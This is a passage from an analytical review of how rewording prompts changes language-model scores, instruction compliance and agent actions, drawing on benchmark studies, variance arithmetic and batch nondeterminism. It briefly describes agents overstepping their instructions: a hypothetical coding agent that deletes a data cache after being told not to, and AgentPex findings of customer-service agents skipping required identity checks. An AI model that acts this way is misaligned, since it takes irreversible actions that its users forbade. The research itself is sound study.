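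| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
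| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The usual scoring for MATH was already stable because its program recognises different ways of writing the same expression, so careful marking doesn't require a judge model. The judge also helped with an older model, Llama-2-7B, whose family had the largest figures in FormatSpread. It reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent.

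The results for GPQA Diamond are less reassuring. The correlation is 0.50, so the ranking of the four open models still often changed with the prompt. Adding three commercial models raises the correlation to 0.90, probably because those models stayed ahead of the open ones under every prompt.

A judge model can also introduce variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own ARC-Challenge answers, the standard deviation of its scores was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. In the *JudgeSense* benchmark (2026), one judge model gave inconsistent verdicts on more than a fifth of prompts when they were repeated unchanged. Hua and colleagues' judge had the easier task of comparing replies with known answers, and it agreed almost perfectly with human markers on multiple-choice questions. It agreed with them least on NarrativeQA, where the human markers also disagreed more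 with each other.

For multiple-choice questions, the comparison changes two things at once, because likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities and the judge grades its written replies. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *When Punctuation Matters*, which compared likelihood scoring with exact matching of written replies. On 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across formats averaged about 16 points with exact matching and 1.5 points with likelihood scoring. All eight open models in the study varied more with exact matching, so likelihood scoring doesn't always exaggerate prompt sensitivity. In both studies, though, Gemma's average performance was fairly stable under at least one scoring method.

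### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

Tests on larger models are further evidence that earlier experiments overstated the problem. Seleznyov and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of their tasks, varying the format much as FormatSpread does. They gave each model two solved examples in the same format as the question.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average spread between formats |
|---|---|---|
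| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI presented as unusually literal, had a fifth of Llama's spread. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want literal agents. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 but slightly more sensitive, so a more capable model is not necessarily steadier. On some individual tasks, both models' spreads still reached 8 to 10 points. Both models date from 2025, and the tests did not include longer work such as writing or multi-step reasoning.

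Seleznyov and colleagues also asked each question in several formats and took the most common answer. Majority voting narrowed the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and brought GPT-4.1's average spread down to 1.8 points. It can reduce errors without identifying which part of the prompt caused them. However, it requires several runs per question, and an agent would have to collect its votes before acting, because it can't undo a deletion if most of the runs choose something else.

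*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also found that prompts had small effects on average scores. Accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompt variants. Prompt effects made up only 2.7 percent of the statistical uncertainty in the average score, and most of the rest came from which questions the test happened to include.

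### Stable scores with changing answers

Changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average, so two scores alone set only loose limits on how many answers changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two phrasings. It may get 70 right under both, 10 only under the first, 10 only under the second, and 10 under neither, in which case 20 outcomes depend on the phrasing.

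In general, if the two phrasings have accuracies a and b, the fraction f of questions whose outcome differs must satisfy

|a − b| ≤ f ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

If accuracy is 80 percent under both phrasings, f could be anything from 0 to 0.4. A researcher who knows only the two scores can't tell whether the phrasing affects no questions or 40 in every 100. The range narrows as accuracy rises, and at 98 percent under both phrasings, at most 4 questions in 100 can differ.

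Messing's model of benchmark error shows why averages hide these flips. He separates the effect of a prompt on all questions alike, with variance σ²_φ, from its particular effect on single questions, with variance σ²_αφ. In a test with N questions and V versions of the prompt, the two contribute

σ²_φ/V + σ²_αφ/(N·V)

to the variance of the average score. With one prompt and 1,000 questions, the average retains the first effect in full but only a thousandth of the second. Someone who wants an agent to carry out one particular request faces the second effect undiluted.

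Hua and colleagues' human check shows that many answers do switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions and one model's replies under all twelve prompts, and three students marked every reply as right or wrong. Across the six benchmarks, 27 percent of questions received both right and wrong answers, and on GPQA Diamond 48 percent did. Even on ARC-Challenge, where the judge had found Gemma's average accuracy stable to within half a point, 7 of the 50 questions received both.

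Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that prompts have minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for average scores, but much less so for individual answers. Twelve prompts do offer many chances for at least one to differ, however, and a user who rewords a request once takes a smaller risk. The paper also gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and from it we can estimate that smaller risk. If a fraction p of all the replies are right, two prompts picked at random will disagree on a fraction

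(1 − κ) · 2p(1 − p)

of the questions. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, the combined kappa of 0.81 implies disagreement on at most about 9 percent of questions. For GPQA Diamond the limit is about 16 percent. Some of these changes may also have other causes. The MATH prompts came with different solved examples, for instance, and some verdicts on stories were debatable.

### When the form of the answer matters

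A judge model accepts a correct answer in the wrong format, which makes sense when the aim is to find out what a model knows. But an agent's action can fail because its format is wrong. When Claude Opus 5 writes a tool request as ordinary text, the tool never runs, even though a judge model could fairly mark the choice of action as correct.

Whether a format error counts as a real failure depends on the prompt. Five of Hua and colleagues' twelve multiple-choice prompts specify the form of the reply, such as "Option [choice]". The other seven end with a cue like "Response:" and leave the form open, so it would be unfair to mark a model down for replying with a full sentence. A model that ignores a specified form has failed to follow its instructions, but the judge is told to consider only the selected answer and would give the model full marks if that answer is correct.

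Re-scoring can therefore remove some of the errors that matter for literal compliance. Likelihood scoring also measures these errors poorly, because it doesn't use the model's written output. Exact matching measures them better when the prompt states the required form. Seleznyov and colleagues point out that chatbots and other applications rely on written output, where format sensitivity may be greater.

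### Different phrasings suit different questions

If one phrasing were best for every question, a developer could find it by testing and use it from then on. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, tests how far this is true. He compares two kinds of gap. The *global span* is the difference between the best and worst prompt's average score on a dataset. The *local span* is the difference between the best and worst result for each question, averaged over all questions, where the best prompt can change from one question to the next. The interaction fraction is then

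ρ = 1 − global span / local span

In the example with two phrasings at 80 percent, the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.20, so ρ is 1. Suppose instead that the model answers 15 of the 20 changeable questions correctly only under the first phrasing and the other 5 only under the second. The phrasings then score 85 and 75 percent, the global span is 0.10, and ρ is 0.5. The first phrasing is clearly better overall, but it is the wrong choice for 5 questions. If the first phrasing did at least as well as the second on every question, ρ would be 0.

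Sadrieh measured ρ for four small Llama and Qwen models on eleven datasets, using 5 to 15 human-written prompts for each. ρ averaged 54 percent. It exceeded 70 percent on ANLI, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, because a few prompts did consistently badly, and a developer could learn to avoid those. On most of the other datasets, choosing the prompt with the best average would still leave much of the variation.

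The 54 percent compares extremes, so it isn't the share of statistical variance that comes from the match between prompt and question. Random flips would also raise ρ, because they widen the local span and largely cancel out in the averages. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Sadrieh had fine-tuned them himself. Among the Qwen models, ρ fell from 66 percent for the smallest to 41 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one, while among the Llama models it fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

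Marking errors probably don't explain all of this variation. Sadrieh read one model's replies to the six questions on which its results varied most in COPA, a test where each question has two possible answers. Every reply was one of the two permitted answers, so more lenient marking would not have changed the results. The model split about evenly between the two answers depending on the prompt, and no prompt was consistently best or worst.

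### Why identical prompts can give different outputs

Sampling makes outputs vary even when the prompt stays the same, and developers control it with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, a method known as greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always produce the same output, but it often doesn't.

The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 would give 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 would change nothing. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 would give 1.01 after rounding. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

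Rounding alone would not make results vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order. In a 2025 post discussed by the software developer Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation mainly to changing server load. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which batch a request joins.

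The differences are usually too small to matter. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal probability, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards can diverge. Long reasoning and long agent tasks give this more chances to happen. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Yuan and colleagues showed in 2025 that batch size, the number and type of chips, and numerical precision all affected the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding. Messing cites the same work as reporting standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

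Thinking Machines Lab has published code that gives the same result whatever the batch size, and some serving software has begun to adopt it. This would make errors easier to reproduce and trace, but not to predict. If two actions are almost equally probable, fixing the order of the additions only makes the model choose the same one every time for a given prompt. A small rewording could still make it choose the other.

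### Separating wording from chance

Because of this variation, one run of each prompt can't show whether a changed answer is due to the wording. Romanou and colleagues' estimate of prompt sensitivity has this limitation. So do the flips that Hua and colleagues and Sadrieh found, because both studies relied on greedy decoding to keep outputs fixed. Running each prompt several times solves this problem by showing how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

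For one question, let p be the chance of a right answer under the first wording and q the chance under the second. One run of each gives different outcomes with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the first wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between wordings leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

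Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time under one wording and 60 percent of the time under another. The two wordings will disagree 42 percent of the time, but repeats of the same wording will also disagree 33 percent of the time on average. The change of wording therefore adds only 9 percentage points of disagreement, and the 42 percent figure alone would overstate its effect. The 9 points would in turn understate the change in accuracy, which is 30 points. If the wording had no effect, the added disagreement would be zero however erratic the model was.

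*JudgeSense* uses a version of this calculation for models that act as judges. On all four of its tasks, paraphrasing the instructions reduced agreement more than repeated runs did. *JudgeSense* also warns that random decoding can hide sensitivity to wording. A model that answers correctly every time under one wording and never under another has an excess of 1. If randomness changes its chances of answering correctly to 0.6 and 0.4, the excess drops to 0.04.

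Product recommendations are one case where wording clearly matters more than chance. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) studied commercial systems that look up information before recommending products. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both. Repeating the same prompt gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, while changing only synonyms or sentence structure gave 0.288. Two lists of five products would therefore share between three and four items after a repeat, but only about two after a rewording. Models from two different providers had an overlap of 0.33 when given the same prompt, so rewording a request changed the list about as much as switching providers. Part of the effect may come from the search step, because a reworded request can bring up different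 documents.

How much of the variation comes from the prompt and how much from chance also depends on what researchers measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 percent of the variance in the originality of ideas to the prompt and 11 percent to repeated runs of the same model. For fluency, the prompt accounts for 4 percent and repeated runs for 34 percent. The prompt's shares reflect all differences between the prompts, including differences in meaning, so they don't isolate the effect of form.

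Chance variation limits what a developer can achieve by editing instructions. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures the stability of reasoning systems, finds that changing the prompt can correct systematic errors but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

Repeated runs don't make a benchmark's average much more precise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and calculated that for the median model, repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14 percent. Repetition is mainly useful for measuring how much of the variation is due to chance. In the invented case of the omitted report, about thirty runs of each version would usually be enough to tell a rate of 2 percent from one of 30 percent, but telling 2 percent from 5 percent would take several hundred.

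## Whether reworded instructions are still obeyed, by chat models and by agents

Benchmark scores measure whether a model's answers are right, but someone who runs an agent mainly wants to know whether it will do what they wrote. Several research groups have tested this directly. They give a model a request with conditions a program can check, such as a minimum word count, then reword the request and count how often the output still meets the conditions.

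### Conditions that a program can check

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started with IFEval, a collection of 541 prompts with conditions of this kind. For every prompt, they had a language model write nine variants:

- *Three rewordings* ask for the same thing in other words. A request for a blog post of at least 400 words on sleeping well becomes a request for a blog-style article of the same length on the same subject.
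- *Three extended versions* keep the original request and add a compatible condition, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs.
- *Three altered versions* change a condition or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

Only the rewordings preserve the prompt's meaning. The paper's main measure, *reliable@k*, counts a task as a success only if the model meets the conditions in all k versions of the prompt.

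GPT-5 met the conditions of 95.9 percent of the original prompts. For 90.4 percent, it met them in the original and in all three rewordings. So for 5.5 percent of tasks, GPT-5 obeyed the original prompt but disobeyed at least one rewording. The average rewording therefore caused failures on between 1.8 percent of all tasks, if each of these tasks failed in only one rewording, and 5.5 percent, if each failed in all three. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, fell from 61.6 to 48.4 percent. It therefore failed at least one rewording of more than a fifth of the tasks it had originally got right, compared with about 6 percent for GPT-5.

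The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a drop of up to 61.8 percent. That drop is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and it covers all ten versions of each prompt, including those with different conditions. With rewordings alone, the same model fell from 58.0 to 41.4 percent.

Chance may explain part of these losses, because Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding instead of running each prompt several times. The failures also tend to fall on the same tasks. If GPT-5 had a 95.9 percent chance of obeying each version independently, it would obey all four versions of a prompt about 85 percent of the time (0.959⁴ ≈ 0.85), but it actually did so 90.4 percent of the time. Developers can therefore often find fragile prompts by testing a few rewordings.

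A developer who fixes a problem by adding a sentence to a prompt expects the existing instructions to keep working. The extended versions test this. GPT-5 met the original conditions with the original prompt and all three extended versions for 86.5 percent of tasks. For another 9.4 percent, at least one compatible addition led it to break a condition it had met with the original prompt.

Dong and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on length limits with Qwen3-8B, using 48 prompts and every limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, even though any answer that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. A reader comparing the two prompts would not expect more failures with the easier one.

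The most effective remedy tested was to generate several answers in parallel and reject the bad ones. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model became more reliable than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The method requires a way to recognize bad answers.

### The right category in a broken format

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, a 2026 workshop paper, Maiti and Chowdhury separated what a model decides from whether it presents the decision as instructed. They had eight small open models sort 4,000 short news items into four categories. They asked for each result in JSON, a format that programs can read, with exactly three fields: the category, a five-to-ten-word passage copied from the item, and a list of three short phrases also copied from it.

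They wrote three rewordings of the prompt and ran each version three times. The table shows the percentage of outputs that met all the requirements for the three fields, ignoring any extra text around the JSON.

| Model | Original prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 0.7 | 58.0 | 8.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 11.7 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 0.8 |
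| Granite-3.3-8B | 26.8 | 34.6 | 23.2 | 12.0 |
| LFM2-8B | 26.0 | 12.1 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 34.8 | 46.8 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| Hermes-3 (8B) | 40.5 | 40.2 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 40.8 |

After the first rewording, Qwen almost never followed the required format, but it chose the same category as before for 94 percent of items. Chance cannot explain the fall in compliance, because when Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the original prompt, Qwen's output was valid in all three runs or invalid in all three for 91 percent of items. Qwen would have appeared very stable if a judge model had scored only the category, but a program that needed the three fields would have stopped working.

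Qwen may have failed the first and third rewordings because they leave out the terms "a list" and "valid JSON object". The original prompt and the second rewording, which Qwen did not fail, both require the copied phrases to be "a list" and ask for a "valid JSON object". In the paper's example of a failure, Qwen wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that JSON requires for a list.

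A word missing from these two rewordings could plausibly explain Qwen's failures, although Maiti and Chowdhury did not test this, and a programmer would know that several values in one JSON field need a list. The same explanation doesn't fit Llama, which did badly with the second rewording, where both phrases are present, and nearly as well as before with the third, where both are missing. Mistral and Hermes hardly reacted to any of the changes. Even a careful reader who noticed the missing word would therefore have had to know which model would run the prompt to predict the failures.

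All eight models are small, and the best combination of model and prompt produced valid output only 58 percent of the time. Larger models probably follow a format like this more reliably, but the study did not test any.

### Opinions and choices between two actions

Developers and safety researchers also use prompts to find out what a model tends to choose when its instructions don't specify a choice. If they test only one wording, they can mistake an effect of the phrasing for a lasting tendency of the model.

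In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 questions about topics such as education and public policy, each in five additional wordings. The models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For each question, the researchers counted how many of the rewordings received the most common answer. The most consistent model, DeepSeek Reasoner, gave its most common answer about 91 percent of the time.

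Even with 91 percent agreement, between 15 and 45 percent of the questions received more than one answer. Each question had five rewordings, so an average of 0.45 answers per question differed from the most common one. At most three answers to a question can differ, since the most common answer must appear at least twice.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. One question is whether higher education should cost students nothing, and one rewording is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favors generous loans over free tuition could answer no to the first and yes to the second. A language model wrote the rewordings, and only one person checked them. The models tested are also old by now, and the newest include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

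Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested much newer models on choices that a robot might face. In each of the 285 prompts in their benchmark, ProtectionBench, an event could soon damage an object and also affects a person or animal, but puts them in little danger. In one prompt, an e-book reader falls into five centimetres of water where a healthy Labrador is standing. The model must say whether it would first lead the dog out or retrieve the device. Li and colleagues measure how often a model attends to the person or animal first even though the object faces the greater harm. They don't treat either choice as morally correct.

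To check whether the wording mattered, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite every prompt while keeping all the facts and the order of the two options. Two other models then compared each rewrite with its original, and the rewrite was discarded if either model found a change of meaning, a lost detail, unnatural English or too little change in wording. Li and colleagues ran each of the 262 remaining rewrites four times on four models. The table shows how often the models chose the person or animal first.

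| Model | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69 | 11.74 | −2.96 | −6.30 to +0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37 | 19.47 | +2.10 | −4.82 to +9.06 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70 | 15.65 | −1.05 | −5.64 to +3.78 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63 | 73.00 | −5.63 | −22.27 to +9.78 |

All four intervals include zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift. For the first three models, the data rule out an average change of ten points or more, which is better evidence of stability than exists for most older models. Jev's interval is too wide to show much. The check covers only four of the nine models in the study and leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. It also compares overall rates, and a model can keep the same rate while changing its choice on many individual prompts, as happened with the benchmark scores.

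The amount of reasoning had a larger effect than any of these rewordings. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal first in 31 percent of its responses with reasoning switched off, and in 2.5 percent at the highest setting. MiniMax M3 went from 44 percent without reasoning to 5 percent when it could adapt the amount of reasoning to the question. Someone reading only the prompt would not know which setting was in use.

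### Output that stays the same when the meaning changes

A model that answered yes to every question would get a perfect score for consistency but be useless, because its answers wouldn't depend on the questions. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often the answers to original and reworded questions agree than they would by chance. If a model says yes at random nine times in ten, its answers to the original and reworded questions will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), but its kappa will be zero. In the study, kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three steadiest models and only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

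Ignoring a change of meaning does as much harm to prediction as reacting to a change of form. Suppose a reader forecasts an error rate of q for one prompt and q′ for another with a different meaning, while the model's true error rate is r for both. Then

|q − r| + |q′ − r| ≥ |q − q′|

In the example of the coding agent, a reader might expect the agent to delete the data cache every time under the original instruction and never after the user adds "except the data cache". If the agent deletes the cache 60 percent of the time under either instruction, the first forecast is off by 40 points and the second by 60. Whenever the agent's deletion rate is the same under both instructions, forecasts that differ by 100 points must be off by at least 50 for one of them. The user's correction has also failed, even though they worded it correctly.

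ProtectionBench includes a test for this kind of error. In one of the main prompts, a cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. In the reversed version, the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone while the cup falls into a padded box. Across ten reversed prompts, every model protected the person or animal in at least 85 percent of its responses, and five of the nine always did. Claude Sonnet 5 clearly changed its behavior, since it had saved the object first in 93 percent of its responses to the main prompts. The result is weaker evidence for Jev, which had already favored the person or animal in 79 percent of its responses to the main prompts, because a model that always protects the person or animal would pass the reversed test.

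The models were less responsive in a harder test. Li and colleagues first asked two models about the risk to each side separately, then asked which side they would deal with first. They selected conversations in which the model had correctly said that the object faced the greater risk. Before the final question, they edited those earlier answers, either removing any indication of which side was in more danger or rewording them without changing their meaning.

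Dots3-note-prev chose the object 97 percent of the time with its original answers, 91 percent with the reworded ones and 82 percent without the risk judgment. Removing the risk judgment therefore had a larger effect than rewording the answers, as it should. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B were 40, 39 and 46 percent respectively, and the differences are within the margin of error. Its stated conclusion about the risk had no detectable effect on its choice. The scenario's facts stayed in the prompt and the model could still have used them, so the test does not prove that it ignored the risks.

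A related experiment suggests that stating a priority corrects a model's choices much more than stating a relevant fact. Li and colleagues inserted one sentence into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. A sentence stating that protecting a living being should take priority over property raised the share of choices for the person or animal by 19 to 38 points, compared with a neutral sentence of equal length. A reminder that the object was in more danger moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. Adding the relevant fact to a prompt would therefore probably do little to correct an unwanted choice, though inserting text into a model's reasoning is not quite the same as adding it to a prompt.

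In Maiti and Chowdhury's study, all four prompts told the models to output only JSON, without any other text. Falcon3-7B almost never complied, with a rate of 0.0 percent under every wording, so its error rate passes the stability test. A reader could predict this failure from Falcon's earlier output, but would expect compliance from the instruction alone.

### Whether complete instructions solve the problem

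Defenders of agents that follow instructions literally can reply that most sensitivity comes from vague prompts. If a prompt leaves something open, the model has to fill the gap, and small changes elsewhere in the text might affect how it does so. A complete prompt would leave less room for such effects.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this reply in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 requirements that a developer might have for each of three products: a travel adviser, a tool that explains code and one that writes product descriptions. The travel adviser might need to warn users about the weather, for example. Each test prompt stated ten of a product's requirements and left out the other ten. Yang and colleagues varied which ten they included, so they could measure how often models met the same requirement with and without being told to.

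When a prompt left out a requirement, the models met it 22.6 percentage points less often on average, and less consistently. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. The contrast was sharper when the researchers controlled for conflicting requirements, at 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. This suggests that stating a requirement makes a model's compliance with it depend much less on the rest of the prompt.

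Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced a model with a newer version. Compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. After a minor update, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

However, the experiment's prompts differed in which requirements they stated, not in how they worded them, so the small figure of 0.8 points measures how much the surrounding instructions matter. Rephrasing the instruction itself might matter more. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that it does, at least sometimes, because GPT-5 missed some conditions after a rewording even though they were as explicit as a 400-word minimum. Maiti and Chowdhury's prompt spelled out the format at length, apart from the possible gap in two of its rewordings, and half the models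 still reacted strongly to the choice of words.

Stating every requirement can also reduce compliance. Yang and colleagues tried prompts with 1, 5, 10 and 19 requirements, and found that compliance could drop by 19 percent as the number grew. The drop was largest in the smaller of the two models they tested. A longer prompt also has more room for requirements that conflict without its author noticing. Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only the requirements that a model did not already meet by default. One version of this method improved accuracy by an average of 4.8 percent over other approaches and made prompts 43 percent shorter. But someone has to test the model to learn its defaults, and the resulting prompt no longer fully describes what the developer wants. A reader trying to predict errors from the shorter prompt would find many omissions that were harmless for this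 model, and could not tell them from the dangerous ones.

These defaults also make behavior harder to correct. In 41 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. They did especially well on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and poorly on conditional ones, such as mentioning visas only for trips abroad. Suppose a developer who has told the model to open every answer with a summary later decides against summaries. Deleting the instruction may change nothing, because the model would have written the summary anyway. The developer would then have to add an instruction against summaries.

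### The missing comparison between literal and intent-inferring models

Yang and colleagues' findings could support the case for literal models. The models they tested often guessed what a developer had left out, but the guesses depended on the rest of the prompt and on the model version. A literal model would not guess, so it would leave unstated requirements unmet however the prompt was worded. Its users would get worse results from incomplete prompts, but a reader could predict the failures by checking what the prompt left out.

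Maiti and Chowdhury's results suggest the opposite. If Qwen failed because two rewordings left out the word "list", a model that inferred what the author wanted would have supplied the list and passed with all four versions. People rarely keep every detail when they paraphrase an instruction. A model that works out the purpose can still treat slightly different texts as the same request, while a literal model has to treat a dropped word as a possible change to the instruction. It is therefore unclear whether training a model to read literally makes it more or less sensitive to rewording.

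Researchers would need to compare the two kinds of model on the same rewordings to settle this, and none of the experiments described here does so. Dong and colleagues come closest in scale, with 46 models, but they compare them by size, generation, availability and whether they reason before answering. Comparing results across studies can't settle it either. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI trained to be literal, had a small spread when Seleznyov and colleagues changed the format of its prompts, and GPT-4o had a very large one when Su and colleagues changed the character between examples. The studies also used different tasks, so the gap may have nothing to do with literalness.

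A good experiment would train two versions of the same base model, one to follow the text strictly and the other to act on the prompt writer's likely purpose. It would test both on the same rewordings of complete and incomplete prompts, repeating each run to measure chance variation. Commercial models would be a poor choice because they also differ in size, training data and general ability. If the argument for literal agents is right, the literal version's error rates will vary less between rewordings, at least when the prompts are complete. If they vary just as much, a literal model might still have other advantages, such as taking fewer unrequested actions, but its errors would be no easier to predict from the instructions.

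### Agents and long tasks

An agent can reach the correct result while disobeying its prompt. It could, for example, issue the right refund without first confirming the customer's identity as the prompt required. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses AI to extract rules from an agent's prompt and checks the record of the agent's actions against them. In 424 records from a benchmark where agents handle customer service for telecom, retail and airline companies, AgentPex found violations that a check of the final result had missed.

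The study measures whether agents obey their prompts, but not whether they still obey when the prompts are reworded. Using this kind of checker on several wordings of the same task would answer that question. The checker would need the same list of rules each time, because an AI tool that extracts rules from a prompt could itself be sensitive to wording.

A small effect on single decisions can become large over a long task. Suppose that rewording an instruction changes each of an agent's decisions with a probability of 2 percent, and that the agent makes 50 independent decisions. The probability that all 50 stay the same is

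0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The two wordings would therefore lead to different sequences of actions almost two-thirds of the time. The 2 percent figure is hypothetical but plausible. It is near the bottom of the range for GPT-5 on reworded IFEval prompts, where an average rewording caused failures on 1.8 to 5.5 percent of tasks. Each of those tasks asked for a single piece of writing, though, and an agent's choice of which file to open may be either more or less sensitive to rewording.

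Some of this divergence would occur without rewording. If two runs of the same prompt have a 1 percent chance of differing on each decision, they will match on all 50 decisions only 61 percent of the time. Rewording then accounts for the drop from 61 to 36 percent.

Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, which greatly affects how often the whole sequence stays the same. If rewording changes every decision in 2 percent of runs and none in the rest, each decision changes 2 percent of the time and the sequence stays the same in 98 percent of runs. If instead exactly one of 50 decisions changes in every run, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each decision still changes 2 percent of the time, but the sequence never stays the same. An average change rate of 2 percent per decision is therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of sequences staying the same.

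The clustering in Dong and colleagues' data suggests that rewording often affects a task in several versions or not at all, which would make identical sequences more common than the simple calculation predicts. But the results of an agent's actions go back into its prompt, so one change can lead to many more. A researcher can avoid assuming independence by measuring the chance of a change at each step among runs that have matched up to that point. If that chance is 2 percent at all 50 steps, the 36 percent figure holds without that assumption.

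A different sequence of actions can still produce the same result. An agent may read two files in the opposite order and then fix the same bug, or write a faulty line and correct it after a test fails. If only one changed decision in ten affects the result, the chance that a given step changes the result is 0.2 percent rather than 2 percent, and the result stays the same in about 90 percent of 50-step runs (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90).

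Agents can often recover from format errors, because a program that receives an unreadable tool request can report the problem and let the agent try again. Rerunning the same prompt may not help much. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original prompt three times, between 80 and 95 percent of items, depending on the model, produced valid output either every time or never. Olmo had the highest percentage, but mostly because its output was rarely valid. An error message might help more, since it adds new information to the prompt.

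An agent that deletes the data cache has no such chance to recover, even if it makes every later decision as it would have under the other wording.

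## Why form affects output, and whether training removes the effect

A good explanation of prompt sensitivity could still support part of the claim about literal agents. If researchers knew which features of a prompt's wording cause errors, people could look for those features before running an agent, and developers could train models to ignore them. Researchers have proposed several causes. Some help predict roughly which tasks or prompts are risky, but they rarely help anyone choose between two clear wordings.

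### Models that learned to predict text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) argues that this first task affects everything the model does later. When a model is uncertain of an answer, it tends towards text that is generally probable, even if probability is irrelevant to the task.

Experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested this. GPT-4 correctly reversed a sequence of words 97 percent of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 53 percent when it was an improbable string of words. Some of its wrong answers were also fluent sentences. Given a coded sentence that should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

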